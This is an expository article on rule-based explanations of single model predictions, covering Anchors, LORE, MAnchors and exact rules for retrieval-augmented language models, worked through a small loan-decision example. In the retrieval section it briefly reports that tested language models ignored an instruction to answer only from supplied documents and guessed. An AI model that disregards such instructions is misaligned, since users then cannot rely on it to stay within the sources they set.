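# Rule-based explanations of single predictions: how they are built, how short they can be, and how their correctness is tested

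## What a rule explanation claims, and when it is correct

A rule-based local explanation is an if-then rule that accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model. For example, when a bank's model turns down an application, the bank might tell the applicant that the rule was "if income is low and debt is high, then deny". The explanation is local because it covers only that decision and similar cases, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model. Anchors and LORE, two widely used methods for finding such rules, date from 2018 and work without access to the model's internals. Both favour rules short enough to read at a glance. However, a rule that omits a condition may no longer be true, and a reader who sees only the rule cannot tell.

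Loan decisions are a very common example in this literature, partly for legal reasons. In the United States, a creditor who refuses an applicant must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the regulation and the purpose of the law behind it require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

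### Black boxes, instances and rules

A black box is a model that an explanation method can query for predictions without using its inner workings. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti et al., 2018), which introduced LORE, also uses the term for models whose internals can be inspected but are too complicated for a person to read. The instance is the input whose prediction is to be explained. A condition is a test on one feature, such as "age is at most 25", and a rule joins one or more conditions with "and".

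Their example is an applicant aged 22, with no job and no car, who asks for a loan of 10,000 and gets a refusal. The explanation has two parts. One is a factual rule, which the instance satisfies and whose conclusion is the model's actual prediction: if age is at most 25, the applicant has no job and the amount exceeds 5,000, then deny. The other is a set of counterfactual rules, which the instance does not satisfy and which end in a different decision: grant the loan if the applicant is over 25 and asks for at most 5,000, or if the applicant has a clerk's job and a car. (State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, prefer the word "contrastive", because "counterfactual" has a related but different meaning in causal statistics.)

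A single altered input is enough to support a counterfactual, whereas a factual rule makes a claim about every input that satisfies it. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) illustrates the difference with Bob, whom a life insurer has turned down. If the insurer tells Bob that he would get the policy if he quit smoking, he may feel cheated when he learns that his friend Charlie smokes and has a policy. If it tells him that it refuses everybody who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140, he has no advice to act on, but he can see that the insurer treats like cases alike. This is a weak kind of fairness, since a rule that refused everyone over 60 would also provide it, and it holds only if the insurer does refuse every applicant who meets the rule's conditions.

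### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank's model looks at four yes/no features of an applicant:

- A: low income
- B: high debt
- C: short credit history
- D: home owner

The four features are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no, so the 16 possible applicants are equally common. The model ignores D and denies a loan exactly when A and (B or C) holds, which is true for 6 of the 16 applicants. The instance is the applicant with yes for all four features. {A, B} is shorthand for the factual rule "if income is low and debt is high, then deny". One counterfactual rule is "if income is not low, then grant", and another is "if debt is not high and the credit history is not short, then grant".

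The usual alternative to a rule is a list of feature weights. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) samples inputs around the instance, counts the nearer ones more heavily, and fits a small linear model whose weights are the explanation. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) divides the prediction among the features with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. If a denial scores 1 and an approval scores 0, the average prediction is 3/8. SHAP gives 11/24 to A, 1/12 each to B and C, and nothing to D, and adding these to the average gives the prediction of 1.

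Those weights show the applicant that income mattered most and home ownership not at all. They don't show that low income and high debt are enough for a denial, or which other applicants the weights apply to. Someone might apply them to a person with a low income but little debt and a long history, add 3/8 and 11/24, get 0.83 and expect a denial, but the model approves that person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, make this criticism of linear explanations in general. A rule applies exactly when its conditions hold, so a reader can see which cases it covers.

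### Precision and coverage

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule by two quantities. Let f be the black box, x the instance, R a rule that x satisfies, and Q a distribution of inputs z. Then

$$\text{precision}(R) = P_{z \sim Q}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } R\big)$$

$$\text{coverage}(R) = P_{z \sim Q}\big(z \text{ satisfies } R\big)$$

Precision is the fraction of the inputs covered by the rule for which the model makes the same prediction as it does for the instance. Coverage is the fraction of all inputs that satisfy the rule. For the loan model, all 16 applicants are equally likely, so we can calculate both by counting applicants.

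| Rule | Applicants who satisfy it | Denials among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| {A, C} | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| {A} | 8 | 6 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {B} | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {A, B, C} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |

The exceptions to {A} are the two low-income applicants with neither high debt nor a short history. The rule {B} has a precision of 1/2, which is still higher than the 3/8 for a rule with no conditions. The rule {A, B, C, D}, at the bottom of the table, only describes the instance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, an early version of the Anchors work, note that anyone can get perfect precision this way and that the result is useless. Requiring high coverage or few conditions guards against such rules.

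### Correct rules and redundant conditions

A rule is correct when every input in the stated input space that satisfies it gets the stated prediction. Geng and colleagues call this global consistency. Four rules in the table are correct, and {A} and {B} are not.

A condition in a correct rule is redundant if the rule stays correct without it. In {A, B, C}, C is redundant because {A, B} is correct, and B is redundant because {A, C} is correct. But dropping both leaves {A}, which is wrong for a quarter of the applicants it covers. A program therefore has to delete one redundant condition at a time and test the remaining ones again after each deletion. Leaving the extra condition in does less harm than deleting both, but it halves the coverage and may lead the applicant to think that all three problems had to be present.

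How many correct rules without redundant conditions are there? Geng and colleagues prove a lemma that settles it here: no input with the opposite outcome can satisfy a correct rule. Change only A in the instance and the model approves, so every correct rule must contain A. Change B and C together and the model approves again, so every correct rule must contain B or C. That leaves {A, B} and {A, C}. (In the logic literature a minimal set of feature values of this kind is an abductive explanation.)

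The two rules have the same length, precision and coverage, so the applicant's question has no single right answer. Still, an applicant who hears only about income and debt may pay off the debt, reapply and be denied again, because {A, C} still holds. In testing, an evaluator who accepts only {A, B} and marks {A, C} as an error penalises a true rule. Neither rule describes the model completely, since each covers only four of the six denials.

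Confirming that a rule is correct can take a very large number of queries. To confirm {A, B}, we have to query every combination of the remaining features, which here takes four queries. One dataset that Geng and colleagues use has 34 features, and a typical explanation involves ten of them. If every feature has N possible values, the naive check of a ten-feature rule takes N to the power of 24 queries. One alternative is to check a rule only against the rows of a database. The rule "ten open accounts, then deny" then passes if every customer on file with ten open accounts was denied, even though the file may hold only a tiny sample of such customers. Another alternative is to estimate precision from samples, which depends on the distribution Q.

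### Precision has no value until someone names a distribution

Even with the model fixed, the precision of {A} depends on the distribution of applicants. If high debt and short history each occur with probability p, independently of each other and of income, the precision of {A} is the chance that a low-income applicant has at least one of the two problems, which is 1 − (1 − p)². This is 0.19 at p = 0.1, 3/4 at p = 1/2 (the value in the table), and 0.96 at p = 0.8, which would clear the 0.95 threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use in *Anchors*.

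Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, conclude that users may have to measure the quality of an explanation system again in each new setting. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a more pessimistic theorem: if an explanation stands in for a model and is systematically wrong on some region, then shifting enough of the distribution towards that region exposes the error. The error in {A} is exposed this way as low-income applicants without other problems become more common. This can't happen to {A, B}, which has precision 1 under every distribution that contains anyone who satisfies it. The theorem doesn't apply to a correct rule because the rule covers only inputs that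 satisfy its conditions.

Even naming a dataset may not determine a rule's precision. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low incomes, and everyone with high debt is among them. Every high-debt applicant in the records is then denied, so {B} has precision 1. For tabular data, however, *Anchors* queries the model with artificial inputs drawn from a different distribution, called the perturbation distribution. It holds the rule's features fixed and copies the rest of the row from a dataset. This creates high-debt applicants with good incomes, whom the model approves, and the precision of {B} falls to 1/2. Both figures are right, but the first describes the people who apply to this bank, while the second describes how the model responds to people who may never apply. In either case, {B} is not a correct rule unless the stated input space excludes people with high debt and good incomes.

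### Fidelity and faithfulness

Some methods take the rule from a surrogate, which is a simple model (often a small decision tree) trained to copy the black box's predictions. LORE trains a tree on artificial inputs near the instance, called its neighbourhood, and reads the rule off the tree. Fidelity is the agreement between the surrogate's predictions and the black box's on a given set of inputs, so it can change with the set. Guidotti and colleagues report it on the inputs that trained the tree and on the inputs the rule covers, and they also report whether the two models agree on the instance itself.

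In the loan example, a surrogate tree could split only on whether income is low, denying the loan if it is and granting it if not. This tree agrees with the bank's model on the instance and on 14 of the 16 applicants, a fidelity of 0.875. Its rule for the instance is {A}, whose precision is only 3/4. The fidelity is higher because it also counts the eight applicants whose income is not low, who are irrelevant to a rule about denials. State and colleagues define fidelity at a leaf of the tree, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction. For the denial leaf that is 3/4, the same as the rule's precision.

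An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model really does. Precision, correctness and fidelity are among the many measures of faithfulness, and these measures can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such disagreements to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. One measure they study deletes the features named in an explanation and gives a better mark for a larger drop in the model's score. Another keeps only those features and gives a better mark for a smaller drop. In the loan instance, if deleting a feature means changing it from yes to no, the explanation "low income" gets the best possible mark on the first measure, because the model approves the loan once low income is removed. It gets the worst possible mark on the second, because low income alone does not lead to a denial.

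Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish two further properties that are easily confused, "sufficiency" and "consistency". For a rule, sufficiency is the same as precision. Consistency is the share of inputs receiving the same explanation that also get the same prediction. If a bank sends a letter giving the reason "low income" to everyone it denies and to nobody else, consistency is perfect, because everyone who received that letter was denied. But if a quarter of low-income applicants got loans, sufficiency is only 3/4. Those applicants received no letter, so an auditor who read only the letters would not find them.

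Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean different things. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) use it for a score, the correlation between the weight an explainer gives each feature and the effect of removing that feature. Li uses it for closeness to the true relationships in the data.

### True of the model, the surrogate or the world

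The rule "if income is low, then deny" holds without exception for the one-question surrogate but is false of the bank's model. Guidotti and colleagues state that LORE's rules are consistent with the surrogate by construction. This consistency extends to the black box only as far as the surrogate and the black box agree on the inputs the rule covers.

A rule can be correct for a model without being true of the world. The rule {A, B} is correct for the bank's model, and it would remain correct even if most people with low incomes and high debts would repay. A regulator would then find the rule useful because it accurately describes a bad policy. Rewriting it to fit the repayment data would hide the problem.

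Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same split for feature weights. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, since the model never used it. Another, which accounts for correlations in the data, gave it some. They recommend the first method for a refused borrower, who needs to know about the bank's model, and the second for biology. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the second method recovered more of those genes.

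Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that the gap remains even with a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes. For example, a short credit history might predict default only because people with short histories tend to have insecure jobs. The rule {A, C} would then be correct and the bank's predictions good, but a borrower whose credit history grew longer while their job stayed insecure would be no more likely to repay.

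## How Anchors searches for a rule

Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is high enough. The user sets a precision threshold τ, usually 0.95, and a small error probability δ. For most models the program cannot compute precision exactly and has to estimate it from samples, so Ribeiro and colleagues state the requirement as a probability. Among all rules R that the instance satisfies, the search should return the solution of

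$$\max_{R}\ \text{coverage}(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{precision}(R) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The parameter τ is the minimum precision a rule must have. At τ = 0.95, up to one in twenty of the inputs that satisfy the rule may get a different prediction. The parameter δ limits the probability of accepting a rule whose true precision is below τ because of sampling error. At δ = 0.05, that probability is at most one in twenty. Even an anchor whose true precision reaches τ may therefore have exceptions, so it need not be a correct rule.

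Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 workshop version looked for the shortest rule with sufficient precision. It used length as a proxy for the reader's effort and noted that longer rules cover less. In the loan model, every added condition halves the coverage, so this objective agrees with the 2018 one, which maximizes coverage. The two differ when a condition is rare. Suppose the bank also denied everyone with a past bankruptcy, and one applicant in a hundred had one. For a bankrupt applicant with a low income and high debt, the shortest rule is "if bankrupt, then deny", which covers 1% of applicants. The rule {A, B} is longer but covers 25%, so it ranks higher under the 2018 objective.

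Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) report in *A Sea of Words* that the default implementation for text still uses the older objective of minimising rule length, because coverage takes a lot of computation and there is often no collection of texts to measure it on.

### From an instance to candidate rules

The program first lists the conditions that the instance satisfies. In a table, each column gives one condition, either a category such as "married" or, for a number, a range such as "28 < age ≤ 37". In a text, each condition is the presence of a word. The program cuts an image into patches called superpixels, and each condition is the presence of a patch. An instance with d conditions has 2^d possible rules, so the loan applicant has 16, while a row of a table with 34 columns has about 17 billion.

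To estimate a rule's precision, the program queries the model on inputs from the perturbation distribution. For tables, each input keeps the rule's feature values and takes the others from a row in a dataset. For text, the 2018 method keeps the words in the rule and replaces each remaining word with a random one of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. "This movie is not bad" might keep "not" and "bad" while the rest changes. For images, it keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues call this image distribution "quite unrealistic", but they used it to find that an image classifier still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when the patches of dog appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body.

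The search starts from the empty rule, which every input satisfies. In each round, it tries adding each possible condition to the current rule, keeps the resulting rule with the highest estimated precision, and tests whether that precision is reliably above the threshold τ. It stops when a rule passes this test.

Querying the model takes up nearly all of the search's computing time. A fixed number of samples per candidate rule would waste queries on clearly poor candidates and might still be too few to separate the close ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws one input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction is the same as for the instance being explained. The aim is to find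 the best rule with as few queries as possible.

They use KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) introduced in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. If a share p of n samples matched, the bounds are the lowest and highest values q for which

$$n \left( p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \right) \le \beta$$

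The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate of q would fit an observed rate of p. β sets how cautious the bounds are and grows slowly as sampling continues. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, whose width does not depend on p. KL bounds become narrower as p approaches 1, and an anchor's precision must be near 1.

At each step, KL-LUCB draws samples for the candidate with the highest observed precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first candidate's lower bound. The first candidate's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ.

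### The search on the loan model

In this example, τ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. We calculate β as in Alibi, an open-source library from Seldon whose code draws samples in batches of 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the observed shares match the true precisions as closely as whole numbers allow. The empty rule has a precision of 3/8, so the search moves on to rules with one condition.

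| Candidate | First batch: matches | Bound that matters | At the end: matches | Bound that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 75 of 100 | lower, 0.50 | 225 of 300 | lower, 0.60 |
| {B} | 50 of 100 | upper, 0.74 | 100 of 200 | upper, 0.68 |
| {C} | 50 of 100 | upper, 0.74 | 100 of 200 | upper, 0.68 |
| {D} | 38 of 100 | upper, 0.63 | 38 of 100 | upper, 0.64 |

After the first batch {A} leads, but the upper bounds of {B} and {C} are well above its lower bound. The program draws another batch for {A} and {B}. Now {C} has the highest upper bound among the rivals, so the next batch goes to {A} and {C}. The gap is then 0.08, which is within the tolerance, and {A} wins the round. {D} never gets a second batch, though its upper bound rises slightly because β has grown. The round takes 800 queries, far more than the 16 it would take to check every possible input to this model. Sampling is useful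 only when there are far too many inputs to list.

{A} is not an anchor, because its observed precision is 0.75 and even the upper bound that Alibi uses for this test is only 0.81. The candidates for the second round are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Every sample for {A, B} and {A, C} matches, because both rules are correct. No amount of sampling could separate them, so without the tolerance the program would never stop. After 200 samples each, their lower bounds are 0.94 and their upper bounds are 1, which is within the tolerance. Which of the two the program picks depends on chance.

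The final test compares the winning rule's lower bound with τ. For a rule with no exceptions in n samples, that bound is δ^(1/n), or 0.985 after 200 samples, so the rule passes. It would have passed after 59 matches in a row. The applicant is told either "low income and high debt" or "low income and short credit history", and another run could give the other answer. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports the same behavior on text: when a prediction is easy, several anchors may qualify, and the official implementation picks one at random.

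This greedy search can never undo a bad choice, and it stops at the first anchor it finds, whatever its coverage. In the bankruptcy example, it would stop after one round with the rule that covers 1% of applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search in all their experiments. It keeps the ten best candidates in each round and returns the anchor with the most coverage of all those it finds. Once it has found one anchor, it discards every candidate with less coverage, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. In the bankruptcy example, the beam search finds the narrow rule first but also keeps {A} as a candidate, so it reaches {A, B} in the next round and returns it.

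### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the chance that sampling error makes a rule look more precise than it is, for one model and one distribution of inputs.

When high debt and short history each occur with probability 0.8, {A} has a precision of 0.96 and should pass at τ = 0.95, but confirming this takes many samples. If the observed share stays at 0.96, the lower bound rises above 0.95 only after about 2,660 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with candidates that are hard to separate, and suggest a larger tolerance or a cap on the number of samples. In the final test, Seldon's code by default accepts a rule once the observed share reaches τ and the lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05. {A} then needs only about 120 samples, but the statistical assurance is for a precision of 0.90, not 0.95. The code also repeats the test after each new batch without making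 it stricter, which gives a bad rule extra chances to pass.

The guarantee does not cover the choice of distribution. In the earlier example, {B} had precision 1 on the bank's records and 1/2 on artificial applicants, and both values could come with the same statistical assurance. Later researchers have tried other perturbation distributions for this reason.

A separate problem is that discretisation can make the precision threshold unreachable. For tables, the program divides each numerical feature into ranges, often quartiles or deciles, before the search begins. Suppose a model denies everyone who owes more than 12,000, the applicant owes 13,000, and the range is 10,000 to 15,000. If debts are spread evenly over the range, only 60% of the inputs drawn from it exceed the model's cut-off. No rule built from these ranges can then reach a precision of 0.95, however many conditions it has.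 Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the search always ends because a rule that matches the instance exactly is a valid anchor, but the longest rule built from ranges matches only the instance's ranges, not its exact values. According to Alibi's documentation, the threshold may then be out of reach. In that case, the library returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that failed.

The search can also miss the best rule because it builds rules one condition at a time. Take a model that denies a loan exactly when B and C have the same value, and an applicant with yes for both. The rule {B, C} is correct, but {B}, {C} and every other single condition have a precision of 1/2. With four features this is not a problem, because a beam of ten keeps every single condition. With 34 features, the ten conditions kept after the first round depend on sampling noise, and there is a 49% chance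 that they include neither B nor C. The search can reach {B, C} only by extending one of the two, so if it drops both, any anchor it finds later contains B, C and at least one redundant condition, and covers at most half as many inputs as {B, C}.

The statistical guarantee for each round covers only the comparison between that round's candidates, so it holds in all these cases. It does not establish whether the rule has exceptions, but logic solvers can determine this for some kinds of model.

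### The experiments of 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users. They used three tabular datasets, which record whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a released prisoner is arrested again, and whether a Lending Club loan turns out badly. They trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each dataset. They then produced explanations for one set of cases and applied them to another. The simulated user of an anchor made predictions only for cases that satisfied the rule, whereas the naive user of LIME applied its linear weights to every case.

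The anchor predictions were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and model, and the naive LIME predictions were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. Two of the nine anchor figures are just below 95%, but this does not violate the guarantee, because the 95% threshold applies to perturbed rows and these figures were measured on real ones.

Because a naive user is easy to beat, they also simulated one who used LIME only when it gave a confident prediction. They tuned the cut-off on the test data until this user was as precise as the anchor user, which no real user could do. At equal precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and anchors in four. On the income data LIME covered about twice as much, and on the loan data anchors covered two to three times as much. Anchors therefore have no general advantage in coverage, but they spare the user from having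 to guess a cut-off, and the tuned values for LIME ranged from 67% to 91%.

A single anchor often covers few cases. On the re-arrest data with boosted trees, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors picked to have little overlap together covered about 50%. In the 2016 version, Ribeiro and colleagues covered 65% of the income data with two well-chosen rules and 81% of a hospital readmission dataset with another two. They pointed out that these models behave simply over much of the input space, which favours rules.

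The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and re-arrest data, each participant looked through ten predictions without explanations and then tried to predict the model's output on ten new cases. They did the same after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. Each participant saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other. In another task, they predicted the output of a model that answers questions about a picture. For each of two images, they did this for 20 questions before seeing explanations and 20 after. Participants were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives the share of answers that were right and, in brackets, the share of cases they answered.

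| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100.0% (43.1%) |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| Questions, first image | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Questions, second image | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

People with an anchor were rarely wrong, mostly because they knew when not to answer. Multiplying the share of cases people answered by their precision gives a rough comparison. On the income data, people with LIME were right on about 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while people with an anchor were right on 43% and wrong on none. Which is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. On the re-arrest data, people with one LIME explanation were as precise as people with an anchor and answered more than twice as many cases.

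The results changed when participants saw a second explanation. Precision on the income data was then 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME, but on the re-arrest data it was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME. Participants were also faster with anchors in every comparison. On the income data after one explanation, for example, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

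These 2018 results come from a small group of people with technical training, and LIME was the only method compared with Anchors. They are good evidence that people can tell when a rule applies, but weaker evidence about whether the rule is correct, because a participant who applies an anchor to ten cases is unlikely to see an exception that affects one input in twenty.

The anchors in the study had between one and five conditions, but the method does not limit the number. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions for a married blue-collar worker whom the model predicted, with a probability of 0.57, to earn more than $50,000. Almost any change to this person's attributes would have changed the prediction. A reader learns little from such a long rule except that the case is borderline, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases.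 They also note that two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input, though they considered this unlikely.

### Reusing earlier rules

The 2018 explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes each. When the black box is a language model, every sample requires a call that takes a lot of computation. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026; first released in 2025) reports an average of 513 seconds per explanation for Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, classifying short film reviews as positive or negative.

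MAnchors keeps a memory of earlier searches. When it explains an input for the first time, it runs the ordinary search and also stores an intermediate rule, one that has reached a precision of 0.8 but not yet 0.95. Such rules are short and general, so they are more likely to be useful for other inputs. For each new input, the program looks up the most similar one in memory. If nothing is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search.

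If the program finds a match, it adapts the stored rule in two steps. The first, "horizontal transformation", replaces each condition with the closest one in the new input. A rule that requires the word "best" might then require "nice", because the two words lie close together in a text model's numerical representation. The second, "vertical transformation", adds conditions in the usual way until the precision reaches the threshold. The program therefore skips the early rounds of the ordinary search, which sample many weak candidates.

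On the film reviews, MAnchors cut the average time from 513 to 59 seconds, a speed-up of 8.74 times, and used 87% fewer samples. The gains were smaller for models that need less computation. MAnchors was between 1.7 and 2.1 times as fast on the income data, on the same reviews with a random forest, and on an image classifier, partly because sampling takes up less of the total time in those cases.

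The rules for Llama 2 grew from an average of 4.34 conditions to 5.39, an increase of 24%, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, while precision stayed nearly the same. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored inputs that were not similar enough to the new ones. The second step only adds conditions, so if the borrowed condition about "nice" turns out to be redundant, it stays in the rule. A stricter similarity threshold would reduce the problem but require more full searches at the start. Yu and colleagues had searched for the settings that gave the greatest speed while keeping the average change in length below 25% and in coverage below 10%, so they had already decided to accept somewhat longer rules.

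Yu and colleagues also used a higher δ than Ribeiro and colleagues, 0.6 (which they describe as the default) instead of 0.05. Under the formula at the start of this section, a δ of 0.6 requires only a 40% probability that the precision reaches τ. Yu and colleagues used the same value for both methods, so the speed comparison is fair, but the precision of the resulting rules is much less assured than that of the 2018 rules.

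### Exact rules about retrieved documents

Sampling is unnecessary when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, apply this to language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. The conditions in their rules are about which documents the model receives. A "retention rule" might be that whenever document 2 is present, the model recommends an ineffective treatment. An "omission rule" is the same except that its condition is a document's absence. The user chooses which property of the answer to look for, and a second language model can judge whether an answer has it.

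With three documents, the rule about document 2 covers four combinations, and the program confirms it only if all four give the stated result. The search starts with the full set and removes documents one at a time. When a combination fails, the program can skip all its subsets, because a retention rule about any of them would also cover the failed combination. The number of combinations still doubles with each added document, and Rorseth and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten documents. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and finding all retention rules took about 500 calls to the model, while finding all omission rules took about 250.

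A rule that passes is correct for a small set of inputs, namely this question with any selection of these documents. But language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the rule is exact only for the answers the program received. To see how much this matters, Rorseth and colleagues took 50 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question should need two particular documents, and added three irrelevant documents to each question. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, taking a majority vote over one to ten answers, and found that the number of answers made almost no difference.

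The program found nearly all the retention rules the benchmark predicts, but it also found many that the benchmark does not predict, in which the models answered correctly without having both documents. Sometimes a supposedly irrelevant document contained the answer. For example, documents about early Beastie Boys songs revealed whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. In other cases, the models ignored the instruction to use only the documents and guessed, often correctly. The unexpected rules count as errors against the benchmark, but many of them describe the models accurately.

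## How LORE and related methods read rules off a local decision tree

Anchors searches for a rule directly, whereas LORE reads one off a small surrogate tree trained near the instance. Guidotti and colleagues base LORE on an assumption that also underlies LIME and Anchors: a model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different predictions, may be very complicated overall but is probably simple close to any one instance. A small tree can then follow the boundary there.

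A tree also sets its own cut-offs for numerical features, so it avoids the problem that fixed ranges cause for Anchors. If a model denies everyone who owes more than 12,000, the tree can split at or very near 12,000.

### Breeding a neighbourhood

LORE does not assume access to the black box's training data, so it generates its own data to train the tree. It uses a genetic algorithm, which searches by keeping the best members of a population, recombining them and changing them at random. The algorithm runs once to find neighbours with the same prediction as the instance and once to find neighbours with a different prediction. Each run supplies half of the neighbourhood, which usually has 1,000 inputs, so the tree has plenty of examples from both sides of the decision boundary.

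Each run starts with copies of the instance. In every generation, the program selects the members with the highest scores, makes some pairs swap the values of a few features, and replaces other values with random draws from that feature's distribution in a dataset. It stops after ten generations. The scores come from two fitness functions:

$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 - d(x,z)) - I[z = x]$$

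$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = I[f(z) \neq f(x)] + (1 - d(x,z)) - I[z = x]$$

Here f is the black box, x is the instance and z is a candidate neighbour. I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. It combines both the share of categorical features that differ between x and z and a normalised distance for the numerical features. The last term penalises exact copies of x.

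In the loan model, d is the share of the four features that differ. For the applicant with yes for all four, some candidates score as follows.

| What differs from the instance | Prediction | Distance | Same-prediction score | Different-prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | deny | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Home ownership | deny | 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Income | grant | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Debt and credit history | grant | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

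Neighbours with the wanted prediction always outscore those without it, and among them, closer neighbours score higher. The formulas don't reward variety. The search run for approvals therefore favours applicants who differ only in income over those who differ in both debt and credit history, although both kinds matter for describing the model.

### From the tree to the rules

The program queries the black box for the prediction on every neighbour and trains a decision tree on the results. If the neighbourhood contains enough applicants of each kind, the tree for the loan model might be:

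- Income not low: grant
- Income low:
  - Debt high: deny
  - Debt not high:
    - Credit history short: deny
    - Credit history not short: grant

The instance has a low income and high debt, so it reaches the first "deny" leaf. The conditions along its path form the factual rule {A, B}. A tree that split on credit history before debt would copy the model equally well but give the rule {A, C}. Chance can determine which rule the applicant receives, as with Anchors.

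To find counterfactual rules, LORE counts the conditions that the instance fails on each path ending in "grant" and keeps the paths with the fewest. The instance fails one condition on the path "income not low" and two on the path "income low, debt not high, history not short", so LORE returns only "if income is not low, then grant". An applicant who can't earn more doesn't learn that clearing the debt and waiting for a longer credit history would also work, even if they could do both.

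With numerical features, the program can turn a counterfactual rule into a specific altered input. The 2019 journal version of the work, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, gives the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny", and one of the counterfactual rules requires an income above 900. The program makes the smallest change that satisfies each failed condition, so the altered applicant has an income just over 900 and is otherwise the same.

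A path can also contain redundant conditions. Consider an applicant with a low income, little debt and a short credit history. The path in the tree above gives the rule "if income is low, debt is not high and credit history is short, then deny". This rule would still be correct without the debt condition, and including it might lead the applicant to conclude that having little debt counted against them. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues acknowledge that paths need not be minimal in their 2022 paper on a later version of LORE, *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*. They don't shorten the paths because the rules in their experiments were already very small.

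### Where a correct rule for the tree fails for the model

LORE's factual rule is accurate only to the extent that the tree's predictions match the black box's in the instance's leaf. The fidelity of the whole tree is a poor guide to this because it averages over all the leaves. Suppose the tree disagrees with the black box on 8 of 1,000 neighbours, which gives a fidelity of 0.992. If all 8 are among the 20 neighbours in the instance's leaf, the rule's precision is 12/20, or 0.6.

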